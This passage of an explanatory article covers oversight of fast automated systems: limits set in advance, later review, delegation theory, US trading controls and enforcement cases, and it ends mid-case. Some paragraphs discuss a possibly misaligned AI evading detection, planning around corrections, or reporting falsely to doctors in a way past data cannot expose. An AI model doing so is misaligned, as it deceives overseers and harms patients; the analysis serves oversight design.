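# Limits set in advance and review afterwards as human oversight of fast automated systems

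## What does it mean to oversee a machine before and after it acts?

Human oversight of an automated system is the work people do to keep the system's behaviour acceptable while it runs without their help. Engineers have studied this work since at least the 1960s, in settings such as vehicles, power stations and chemical plants. It has since become a concern in securities markets, where programs send orders in thousandths of a second, and with AI agents. These are AI systems that use tools to plan and take many steps towards a goal with little human input. In all these settings, a machine can act faster than a person can approve its actions.

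People can oversee a fast automated system without taking part in its individual decisions. Before the system acts, they set an *ex ante limit*, a bound on what it may do, which a machine then enforces. Afterwards, they carry out an *ex post audit*, a review of what the system did. In the two more familiar forms of oversight, a person approves each action or watches the system live.

### One purchasing program, overseen in three ways

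Suppose a wholesaler runs a program that tracks warehouse stock and reorders items when they run low. A purchasing manager is responsible for the money it spends.

She could insist on seeing every order. The program would hold each draft in a queue and send it to the supplier only after she agreed. This is real-time approval, usually called "human in the loop". A mistaken order for nine thousand staplers costs nothing if she spots it, but no orders go out while she is at lunch.

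She could instead let the program send orders without her approval while she watches them on a screen, with a button to halt it. This is called live monitoring, or "human on the loop". It removes the delay of waiting for her, but a bad order goes through unless she presses the button in time.

Or she could write rules on Monday: no single order above $2,000, no more than $20,000 in a day, and only suppliers on a list. The software that sends the orders checks each one against the rules and blocks any that fails. She doesn't need to look at the program during the week. On Friday she reads through the week's orders and might raise one limit, tighten another and remove a supplier from the list.

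Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval from monitoring by asking what happens if the person does nothing. An approver is a "gate", without whom no decision comes out, while a monitor is a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise continues. If the program holds each order for ten minutes and sends it unless the manager objects, she may feel that she is approving orders, but she is monitoring them, because they go out even when she has gone home. The same test separates approval from review. If no order goes out until she has read the batch on Friday, she is still approving orders, however slowly, because she can intervene before they take effect. If she reads on Friday about an order that went out on Tuesday, she can change only later orders.

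Baum and Laux also use "on the loop" for limits set in advance and later review, which they call its "anticipatory" and "asynchronous" modes, but in everyday use the phrase usually refers only to the person at the screen. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI add the term "human-in-command" for authority over whether and how to use a system. Real systems also combine these forms of oversight. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm a lane change and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the same car brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to step in, though a person may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

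### Why speed forces the choice

Decision latency is the time between a situation arising and the response to it taking effect. Real-time approval adds the time a person takes to read and think about each action. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can clear 120 orders an hour, which may be enough for a wholesaler. A trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second would need 30,000 reviewers working at once, and each order would still reach the market 30 seconds late.

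*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when requests exceed what reviewers can handle. These measures all cost money or slow the work. The easy alternative is for reviewers to approve requests without reading them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has good enough information, time to weigh it, the power to step in and some way to alter the result. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and treats approval of every action as impossible once the chains of action grow long and complex. It keeps approval for chosen checkpoints and adds live monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems.

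Live monitoring requires a person only to notice trouble, but noticing also takes time. Detection lag is the time between a fault starting and a person or device recognising it, and a fast system keeps acting throughout. The US Securities and Exchange Commission worked through an example when it adopted what is now called the Market Access Rule. The SEC (2010) noted that automated trading programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. Suppose one malfunctions and repeats an order for 300 shares at $20 each, and nobody detects the problem for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Even an attentive person might need about two minutes to see an odd number, doubt it and ask a colleague.

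The arithmetic generalises:

loss before a stop ≈ rate of action × loss per action × detection lag

The $720 million is the value of the orders, not the money lost. If the firm bought all those shares and resold them at a price 1% lower, it would lose $60 an order, or $7.2 million in total. The time someone needs to decide and press the button counts in addition to the detection lag, because the system keeps sending orders until the stop takes effect.

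A hard limit caps the loss from a fault because it blocks an action where a soft limit would only warn. If a fault makes the wholesaler's program place worthless $500 orders and nobody notices for an eight-hour day, the loss is $40,000 at ten orders an hour and $14.4 million at one order a second. With the manager's daily limit in force, the loss is $20,000 in both cases. The most she can lose in a day no longer depends on how fast the program runs or how slowly people notice. But the limit resets overnight, so the possible loss grows with each day between reviews. If she looks only on Friday, five bad days can cost her $100,000.

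That relation describes the harm from a single failure. To estimate risk before a system acts, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula banks use for expected losses on loans. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or reach. In a similar formula, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, multiply the probability of failure by the value at risk, the authority the system holds, and the number of further steps the failure passes through before someone catches it. No one has fitted either formula to real deployments, so a firm cannot use them to calculate its risk in dollars. But they show that an organisation that cannot make its system fail less often can still reduce its risk by narrowing what the system may do or checking it more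 often.

Reviewing more often also has a limit. Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, prove that detection cannot replace prevention where the harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which already contains much of the conclusion, but the assumption fits any system that finishes acting before a person reviews it.

### Where the human work goes

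The engineering theory behind this kind of oversight is older than the trading programs. Its central idea is *supervisory control*, which *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

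Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which run in a cycle:

- **Plan**: decide what the computer should do, and when it should stop.
- **Teach**: turn the plan into instructions the computer can carry out.
- **Monitor**: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene**: break in to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
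- **Learn**: draw from experience what would make the next plan better.

Another paper from the same year, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), adds a sixth item between monitoring and intervening, which is discovering that the computer has failed or finished its task. The five-part list includes discovery in monitoring, but it is useful to treat it as a separate job because the detection lag occurs there.

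The functions also run at different speeds. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, feedback within monitoring is very quick, feedback between intervening and teaching takes longer, and feedback from learning to planning comes only at long intervals. When the wholesaler's manager approves or watches orders, she is part of the quick cycle. When she instead sets limits in advance and reviews afterwards, a machine runs that cycle and she keeps the slow one, planning and teaching on Monday and learning on Friday.

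Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that AI agents shift human work to before and after the agents act. The more a process runs itself, the less anyone can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it, and attention drifts in any case. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the operator of an automated process also has to take over sometimes. This is difficult because it requires manual skill and the ability to diagnose the fault, and both fade when people seldom use them.

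Sheridan and Hennessy reported a common belief of their day that, for most complex processes, a human supervisor was far better than any computer-based controller in unusual circumstances. Computers have improved a great deal since. But if any of that advantage remains, setting limits in advance and reviewing afterwards makes poor use of it, because the person who might recognise unusual conditions on Wednesday last thought about the program on Monday.

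### A limit, a stop and a review

To work, human oversight of a fast automated system needs a limit that a machine enforces, a way to stop the system when the limit turns out to be wrong or incomplete, and a review afterwards that can change the limit.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes a pre-authorised "action envelope" for defensive actions that cannot wait for a person, such as cutting off a computer that is sending out stolen data. An accountable person decides in advance which kinds of action the machine may take at speed, and within what bounds. Each action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Actions that nobody was willing to authorise in advance still need real-time approval, and if one cannot wait for it, the machine may not take that action.

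The stop is needed because limits cover only what their author thought to measure. The wholesaler's program could place a $50 order for the wrong printer ink every hour for a week, from a listed supplier, without breaking a rule. A warehouse worker who notices the boxes needs a way to halt the program, or at least to reach someone who can. A device can do the same job if it tracks something the limits don't cover, such as a sudden rise in returned goods.

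Baum and Laux argue that a constraint nobody can revisit during the system's life is part of its design, not a form of oversight, so a review must be able to lead to changes. The SEC's rule combines limits set in advance with later review. Brokers must have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and their surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. At least once a year, brokers must also review whether the controls work and promptly address any problems.

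A revision also has to take effect in time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues ask that changes reach the system on a timescale that matches the inspections. Otherwise, the next inspection covers behaviour under the old instructions. If the manager's new limits take three weeks to install, she will spend the next three Fridays reading about a fault she has already written limits to correct.

Regardless of speed, review can reveal patterns that are easy to miss when approving actions one at a time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues imagine an AI agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. If she had approved each refusal separately, she might have agreed to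 every one. She sees the pattern only when she looks at the whole week, and she can then write a rule that protects time for students.

### Control without seeing the action

When the purchasing manager approves each order, she is in control in a clear sense, because her agreement is part of the cause of everything the program buys. When orders are instead governed by limits set in advance and reviewed later, she may never hear of a given order. Baum and Laux write that limits and later review act on the decision process and cannot alter the individual decision as it happens.

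Research on oversight suggests that she would still need to meet four conditions, which *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier work. She needs epistemic access, an adequate understanding of the system and its situation, and causal power, the ability to intervene in ways that influence what the system does. She also needs self-control and fitting intentions, which roughly mean being in a fit state to do the job and intending to do it. A sober, conscientious manager meets those last two under either form of oversight. But she now learns on Friday what the program has done, and apart from using the stop, she can affect only orders it has not yet placed.

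An organisation can also have every oversight mechanism in place and still have little control. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". Baum, Kiener and colleagues make a similar point about people who write instructions and keep logs for form's sake. They add that if nobody can make a system genuinely open to oversight, its owner should hold off using it. A system with set limits and a full archive of records could still fail this demanding standard. This leaves open what keeping control requires when no person sees an action before it happens.

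## When is it better to set limits than to approve each decision?

Economists have studied a general version of the purchasing manager's problem since the 1970s. A *principal*, who is responsible for a decision, can leave it to an *agent*, who knows more about the circumstances but has somewhat different aims. In this literature an agent is anyone who acts on another's behalf, usually an employee or a regulated firm. If the principal lets the agent decide freely, he will use his knowledge but also pursue his own aims. She can prevent this by making the decision herself, but then she loses the benefit of what he knows. A limit set in advance is a compromise between these options, and the theory of delegation shows where to set it and when it works better than approving each decision.

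### The delegation problem

Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. The principal cannot see the facts that determine the right decision. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which she also cannot promise payments that depend on what the agent does. She can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks the one he likes best.

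She would not do better by asking the agent what he knows and correcting his answer, because he would anticipate the correction. If he always wants ten units too many and she subtracts ten from his request, he will ask for twenty too many. Ball and Gao (2023) note in *Benefiting from Bias* that committing to any fixed rule for turning an agent's reports into decisions is equivalent to offering him a set of decisions to choose from.

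Holmström proved that in the simplest case the best set of permitted decisions is a single unbroken range, or interval. If the agent always leans towards more, the limit is just a cap. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, let the agent's bias vary with the circumstances. An interval is still best if the bias varies gently, but if it varies sharply, the principal does better to permit just two decisions. Alonso and Matouschek later found the exact condition for an interval to be best, and showed that it holds when the principal's and agent's preferences are close enough.

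### Where to put the cap

Suppose the wholesaler's program sets how much of a delivery truck to fill. The right amount, θ, is between 0 (nothing) and 1 (a full truck), and every value is equally likely. The program calculates θ exactly from the sales data, but the manager doesn't know it. Whoever configured the program worried too much about empty shelves, so it orders θ + b. The loss is the square of the error, so it is four times as large for an order that is 0.2 too large as for one that is 0.1 too large.

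With no cap, every order is too large by b and the average loss is b². When θ is close to 1, the wholesaler has to hire a second truck. If the manager ignores the program and always orders half a truck, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

To find the best cap, let θ̂ be the value of θ at which the program's order just reaches it. Ball and Gao give the general condition:

θ̂ + b = the average of θ over all cases where θ is at least θ̂

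The left side is the cap. The right side is the order the manager would place if she knew only that θ is at least θ̂, which is all she can infer when an order hits the cap. Since every value of θ is equally likely, the average above θ̂ is (1 + θ̂)/2. Solving the equation gives θ̂ = 1 − 2b, so the cap is 1 − b.

The expected loss has two parts. In a fraction 1 − 2b of cases the order stays under the cap and the loss is b². In the rest the order is exactly 1 − b, and the error runs evenly from b too much to b too little, which contributes (2/3)b³. Together:

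expected loss = (1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with that cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with one fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, the manager would lose more by using the program without a cap than by ordering half a truck every time. With a cap, the program is clearly worth having. The best cap falls as the bias grows, and when the bias reaches 1/2, the best cap is half a truck and the program no longer adds anything.

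These figures assume that θ is uniformly distributed, but a cap can also be best under other distributions. With a constant bias, an interval is still best as long as high values of θ do not become rare too quickly. A smaller bias makes this condition easier to meet.

### What the cap leaves alone

The cap removes a share of the loss equal to 4b/3, which is 13% at a bias of 0.1 and 40% at 0.3. Every order below the cap is still too large by b, and at a bias of 0.1 these orders account for 0.008 of the remaining loss of 0.0087. A cap stops only extreme actions, so a week without a blocked order is no evidence that the orders were right. Tightening the cap would not help, because it would then block too many large orders on days when the shelves really are empty.

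A cap on a fast machine is probably more valuable than Holmström's model implies, because the model's agent has biased preferences but never malfunctions. Suppose a fault turns one order in 10,000 into an order for 100 truckloads. Without a cap, the squared error on that order is nearly 10,000, so the fault adds about 0.99 to the average loss, roughly 99 times the loss of 0.01 from a bias of 0.1. With the cap at 0.9, the fault adds about 0.00002.

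### What waiting costs

Now let the manager approve each order instead, and suppose she does it perfectly. She investigates, learns θ and changes the order to exactly that. Her only cost is the delay, which we can call d and measure in the same units as the squared errors. For a bias of up to 1/2, the cap is better when

d > b² − (4/3)b³

At a bias of 0.1, setting limits is better than approving each order once the delay does more harm than an error of about 0.09 in every order. At a bias of 0.3, limits are better only when the delay does as much harm as an error of about 0.23. If the harm from delay, d, exceeds 1/12, even ordering half a truck every time is better than waiting for the manager.

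Delay does harm partly because circumstances change while she thinks. If the right order typically moves by 0.1 during her investigation, even a perfect answer will be off by about 0.1 when it takes effect, so d is about 0.01. She should then set a cap for any program whose bias is below about 0.11 and keep approving each order from a more biased program. In a market where prices move within thousandths of a second, d is much larger, so a cap is better for a wider range of biases.

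Perfect approval is also a generous assumption. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who signs whatever the program proposes has only formal authority. The loss under her approval is b² + d, because the bias remains uncorrected and the orders go out late. Any sensible cap gives a smaller loss, however short the delay.

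### Rules before harm, payment after it

The delegation models end when the agent acts, so they don't compare limits with consequences that come later. Economists have studied that comparison for dangerous activities, where a regulator can require precautions beforehand or courts can make whoever causes harm pay for it. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer.

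Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who create the risk, which is an advantage if they understand it best. No official could know, for example, whether a particular tree will fall on a neighbour's garage. But the owner of a dam or a hotel may be unable to pay for the damage from a collapse or a fire, and a person with lung cancer may never find out whether the workplace caused it. A rule set in advance has more effect in such cases than the prospect of paying. Liability costs less to administer, because courts become involved only after harm, whereas inspectors have to be paid whether or not anything goes wrong.

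*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) puts most of this into a formula. A party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society wants it to minimise x + p(x)h. A party that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

In the model, a party spends nothing on care if it owns nothing or has no chance of being sued. A regulator can order a level of care, but doesn't know how much harm each party could cause. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous.

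In Shavell's example, the harm from an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. The best uniform standard, used alone, requires every party to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard if parties own $80,000 each and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, but worse if they own $60,000 each and the chance is 50%.

It is often best to combine limits set in advance with liability afterwards, and the limits can be looser where the threat of liability is credible. With a credible threat, the ideal standard for spending on precautions drops to $70. That standard affects only parties whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm, since the others already spend more than $70 for fear of having to pay. If the threat isn't credible, the standard has to go back up to $86.12, and liability adds nothing.

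The firm that runs a fast automated system usually understands it better than a regulator does, which favours holding the firm liable for harm afterwards. But the system can run up losses larger than the firm's assets before anyone reacts. The threat of having to pay later is then a much weaker deterrent, which favours setting limits in advance.

### Detection and deterrence

The same reasoning applies to rules inside a firm or a market. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking a rule as an ordinary choice, which a person makes if it offers higher expected utility than other uses of the same time. With Y for what the offender gains, f for the penalty in money terms and p for the probability of conviction, the expected utility of an offence is

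p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who is indifferent to risk and has no better alternative, this amounts to Y − pf. The threat of punishment therefore deters only if

probability of detection × penalty > gain

If a trader can make $1,000 by breaking a rule and reviewers catch 5% of such cases, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 to deter the trader. Shavell's point about assets also applies here. If the trader has only $10,000, no fine is large enough, so reviewers have to catch more than 10% of cases, which requires examining more of the record or examining it better.

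Checking rarely and punishing harshly saves money, because detection is expensive and fines are cheap to impose. Becker showed that this approach would minimise the total cost to society if offenders were indifferent to risk. But he also reported a common view among judges that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment. In his framework, this means that offenders like taking risks. With such offenders, halving the checks and doubling the fine leads to more offences.

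### When the agent is a machine

A fine does not deter a purchasing program, but it gives the wholesaler who pays it a reason to repair or restrict the program, so Becker's condition has to hold for the people in charge. An AI agent might respond more directly to the prospect of detection. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues to test an AI many times without revealing which tasks are real. A misaligned AI, whose objectives conflict with its user's, would then either be caught eventually or behave well to avoid detection. The scheme assumes that the AI has imperfect recall and that its behaviour depends on the risk of being caught, which a designer cannot take for granted.

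The delegation models carry over better because they don't rely on payments or fines. A simple program is even easier to manage than Holmström's employee in one respect, because it will not start padding its orders in response to a correction. If the manager learns from Friday's records that every order is too large by 10% of a truck, she can subtract that amount from each order and remove the whole loss, including the part under the cap. An AI agent that can foresee the correction and plan around it may be more like the employee.

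The worked example also assumed that the manager knew a great deal. She could list the possible orders in advance, which nobody can do for an open-ended task. She knew that the program had the correct value of θ. Most importantly, she knew the size and direction of its bias, and a software update can change both. Suppose she sets the cap at 0.9 for a bias of 0.1, and an update raises the bias to 0.3. Her average loss becomes 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the right cap of 0.7. If she sets the cap at 0.7 in case the bias rises, but it stays at 0.1, her average loss is 0.015, which is worse than with no cap. If the update makes the program order too little, neither cap corrects it, and she needs a minimum order.

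The principal may also not know how often each value of θ arises. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a principal can guarantee in the worst case. For a bias b of up to 1/2, no fixed set of permitted actions can guarantee a loss below b², the loss under full discretion. A cap at 1 − b is no better or worse than full discretion by this standard, since its largest error is still b.

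The principal can do better by drawing the limits at random. With a bias of 1/2, she could permit only the action 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise permit any action from 1/2 to 1. This lowers her worst-case expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16. The best random rule always permits one low default action, always forbids a band just above it, and sometimes permits a higher range whose ends vary. The forbidden band stops the agent from choosing an action slightly above the default whenever he likes. The gain is modest when the bias is small. Under the formula He and colleagues derive, the worst-case loss at a bias of 0.3 is 0.081, compared with 0.09 under full discretion, and there is almost no improvement at 0.1. If the principal knows only the largest bias the agent could have, the rule for that bias still gives the best guarantee, even when the bias changes with the circumstances.

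An AI that shares its user's goals may still hold mistaken beliefs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes when a user could hand such an AI any decision. She would have to trust it totally, meaning that whenever she learned that the AI expected some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she would expect the same. Few users could justify that much deference, but they may need less of it to hand over only a particular kind of decision.

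Fudenberg and Liang consider an AI that might be actively hostile, using the example of a risky treatment that helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and not treating scores 0. Knowing only the 40% figure, doctors would treat nobody and score 0. Suppose the doctors let an AI use some new attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask it which group needs treatment. At best, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need it, the AI reports this, and the average score is 0.4. At worst, none of the larger group need treatment, but the AI reports that two-thirds of them do and that none of the smaller group do. This matches the known total of 40%, so checking the report against past data would not expose it as false. The doctors then treat the larger group and score −0.6.

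The designer can reduce this risk by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need the treatment and the AI's attribute separates only 1% of patients from the rest, the AI can cause at most that 1% to be mistreated. Its possible benefit shrinks along with its possible harm. The limit protects patients less when the doctors' own evidence is evenly balanced. If half of all patients need the treatment, an AI with the same narrow attribute can get doctors to treat either the 1% or the other 99%.

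## How do pre-trade controls and position limits bound a trading program?

Before an order reaches a US stock exchange, a broker's computer has to compare it with limits that people set in advance, and block it if it breaks one. Brokers call these checks pre-trade controls. Futures markets also have position limits, which cap how much of a contract one trader may hold. A program can trade freely below either kind of limit, so the protection depends heavily on who sets the limits and how well they set them.

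### An order's path to the exchange

Suppose a fund's program generates an order to buy 1,000 shares at $50 each. Members of a US stock exchange must be registered brokers, so the order travels under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for it. The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires the broker to run several automated checks, including financial ones, before the order goes out. The broker can run them in any sequence.

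A broker sets a credit threshold for a fund, say $1 million, after reviewing its finances and trading patterns. The software rejects any order that would take the fund's exposure past that threshold, so a $50,000 order is rejected if exposure is already $970,000 but passes this check if exposure is $900,000. A broker trading with its own money sets itself a capital threshold instead. Where appropriate, brokers also set thresholds for individual securities or industries.

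The next check is on price and size. The SEC gives the example of someone who wants to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so the credit check cannot distinguish them. Software that compares the order's price with the current market quote rejects the mistaken one.

A third check looks for duplicate orders. In the SEC's example, a malfunctioning program repeats an order for 300 shares at $20. The price and size of each order are acceptable, so the software can detect the fault only by comparing several orders. If this check misses the fault, the credit threshold still applies. At $6,000 an order, a threshold of $1 million lets through 166 orders instead of 120,000, and the program reaches it in about a sixth of a second.

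Duplicate orders are hard to define because some customers send identical orders on purpose. Brokers raised this during the SEC's consultation, and one asked the SEC to drop the requirement. The agency kept it and told brokers to consider each customer's trading patterns and order history.

Finally, the software checks legal requirements that a trader must meet before an order enters the market. It blocks orders for a stock if the exchange has halted trading in it, and orders for securities the customer is not allowed to trade. It also blocks a short sale, which is a sale of borrowed shares, if nobody has located shares to borrow. The broker must also make sure that only people and accounts it has authorised can use the system.

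An order that passes every check goes to the exchange. If it trades, the broker's surveillance staff immediately receive a report of the trade, but they may search for manipulation later.

### Counting orders before they trade

The credit check counts orders when they enter the market, whether or not they have led to a trade. One firm asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades and block further orders once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because exposure builds up too quickly in electronic markets. By the time the broker learned that completed trades had exceeded the limit, many more orders could be waiting at the exchange, and the broker would have to honour any that traded.

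Some strategies place many orders but complete few, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate their risk. The SEC lets a broker discount open orders, using a model of how likely they are to trade. If a fund normally completes 10% of its orders, the broker might count $5 million of open orders as $500,000.

This discount is least reliable when the program malfunctions, because the model is based on how the program behaves when it works. That is also when the limit matters most. If a fault makes the program accept whatever price the market offers, nearly all its orders will trade, and the fund could owe $5 million despite a threshold of $1 million. The SEC requires brokers to keep checking such models against what happens and to correct them, but a correction made after a fault can't prevent the trades that fault has already caused.

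A similar problem arises when a fund trades at several venues. Its broker may want to run the credit check separately at each one. The SEC allows this if the separate limits add up to no more than the overall limit, so a $1 million limit across five venues could become $200,000 at each. The check at one venue does not count orders at the other four, so the broker has to assume that the fund has used up its limits there. Even if the fund has only $50,000 of orders at each of those four, it cannot send $300,000 to the fifth. Splitting the limit blocks some trades that would have stayed within the overall limit, but it keeps the total under $1 million even when the checks do not share data.

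### Who may change the limits

The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange and relied on their assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC objected that such a customer was in effect policing itself. A broker may now buy its software from an outside company and leave it running on that company's premises, but the company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker may decide to adjust the limits. The customer can add stricter limits of its own.

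The SEC made one exception, for a broker that trades on behalf of another broker who knows the final customer better. The first broker can use a written contract to hand over certain legal checks, such as watching the customer's account for manipulation. It must keep reviewing how well the other broker does them, and it remains responsible for the result.

The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the annual review took place. Some firms wanted a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive, partly to make business managers talk to compliance staff.

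The rule requires every broker to have limits but sets no numerical thresholds, because a broker for small investors needs different numbers from one that serves high-speed traders. Each firm chooses how tight its limits are, but they must be "appropriate" and its controls "reasonably designed".

### When a regulator sets the number

In some commodity markets, a regulator sets position limits, which cap the total number of contracts a trader can hold. Checks on the size of each order don't cap that total, so a program that buys ten contracts a thousand times could pass every check and still end up with 10,000 contracts.

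A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity of something at a later date. One corn contract covers 5,000 bushels. As delivery approaches, a speculator who has bought contracts for more corn than the sellers can deliver can charge the sellers whatever he likes to release them from their contracts. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) therefore sets its strictest limits for the spot month, the period around delivery.

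The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* explains that the agency's 2020 rule limits positions in 25 commodity contracts and others linked to them. Each spot-month limit is at or below 25% of deliverable supply, the estimated amount available for delivery. *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*, a summary by the law firm Katten, reports that the estimates are based on data from the exchanges, which the CFTC verified.

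The limit for corn is 1,200 contracts, or 6 million bushels. Platinum has a limit of 500 contracts and palladium 50, and the exchange operator CME Group (2026) still listed both limits for July 2026. For crude oil, the limit falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 in the last days of trading. CME Group applies its limits during the day as well as at the close, so a program cannot exceed one at noon even if it sells the excess by evening.

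Outside the spot month, federal limits apply only to nine agricultural products and depend on open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. The limit is usually 10% of the first 50,000 contracts plus 2.5% of the rest. With 250,000 contracts outstanding, one trader could hold up to 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000 contracts.

Exchanges also set their own limits, which can be no higher than the federal ones (Sullivan & Cromwell, *CFTC Adopts Final Rule for Position Limits*, 2020). For contracts without a federal limit, an exchange can sometimes use an "accountability level" instead. A trader who reaches this level may have to explain the position, stop adding to it or reduce it (CFTC, *Position Limits for Derivatives*, 2021). It works like a soft limit, except that the exchange decides whether the trader may continue.

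A trader could try to avoid a limit by spreading one position over ten accounts. The CFTC therefore adds together all positions that a person controls, and those of any business in which the person owns 10% or more. There are eight exceptions, including one for accounts whose managers trade independently of the owner. Anyone using an exception is supposed to file a notice explaining why it applies. However, according to PRIA's *CFTC Opens Comments on Trader Paperwork Collection Plan*, a summary of a 2026 CFTC notice, traders were not filing the reports that the aggregation rule requires. Without those reports, the CFTC may have to find another way to learn which accounts belong together.

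The limits apply to speculation and exempt genuine hedging. Suppose a grain company has 10 million bushels of corn in its silos and sells 2,000 contracts to protect itself against a fall in price. It is over the limit by 800 contracts, but if the price of corn rises, the gain on its corn offsets the loss on the contracts. To qualify, the position must substitute for transactions in the physical product and reduce a real business risk. The CFTC lists the common types of hedge. For others, a company can apply to its exchange, and the CFTC then has ten business days to object.

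A company with a sudden need can apply for an exemption up to five business days after exceeding the federal position limit. If the CFTC refuses, the company has not broken the rule as long as it applied in good faith and cuts its position within a reasonable time. The federal limit therefore does not by itself block an order. A company that wants to keep a fast trading program within the limit has to build that limit into its own pre-trade checks.

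A limit set by a regulator is also slow to change. Congress called for new position limits in 2010. A court struck down most of the CFTC's first attempt in 2012, and three more proposals failed to become rules before the CFTC adopted a final rule in 2020. *CFTC Finalizes New Limits* (Neeley, 2020) reported that this rule raised the spot-month limit for corn, wheat and soybeans from 600 contracts to 1,200. In the meantime, no competitor could loosen its own limit, but nobody could quickly correct a bad one either.

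### Merrill Lynch and the limit that never bound

A firm that sets its own limits can set them too high to matter. Merrill Lynch put several hard limits on its orders, as the rule required. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), it allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, or about 63 days' normal trading. Merrill set other limits at 25 million shares and cut them to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

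The SEC counted at least 15 occasions between late 2012 and mid-2014 when Merrill's orders disrupted the market. On one of them, 17 May 2013, a trader was selling 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum with less than a minute of the trading day left. According to ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), the trader feared that part of the order was stuck, so he or she entered another for 150,000 shares and told the software to sell aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled every trade at or below $87.56.

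The first order was worth about $36 million. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a law blog's summary of the case, says that most orders from one large division faced a limit of $250 million. Even a sensible size limit might have let the order through, because it was only about 12% of the stock's average daily volume. The damage came from selling so much in the last minute, which a price limit is better able to prevent. Some of Merrill's trading desks missed the rule's July 2011 deadline for installing a price check.

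SEC Actions recounts that Merrill's reviewers confirmed that the controls were in place and working as expected, but did not consider whether such high thresholds could be effective. A limit of 25 million shares passes that kind of review because the software does block an order for 26 million. Merrill had evidence in its own files that the limits did not work, since in a little over three years it had asked the exchanges more than 200 times to cancel trades as clear errors.

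Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was the largest penalty under the rule at the time, slightly more than Knight Capital had paid after losing control of a trading program in 2012. The SEC also found that Merrill had violated the chief executive certification requirement in 2013 and 2014.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created orders in 349 stocks with a total value of $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traces the basket through each control.

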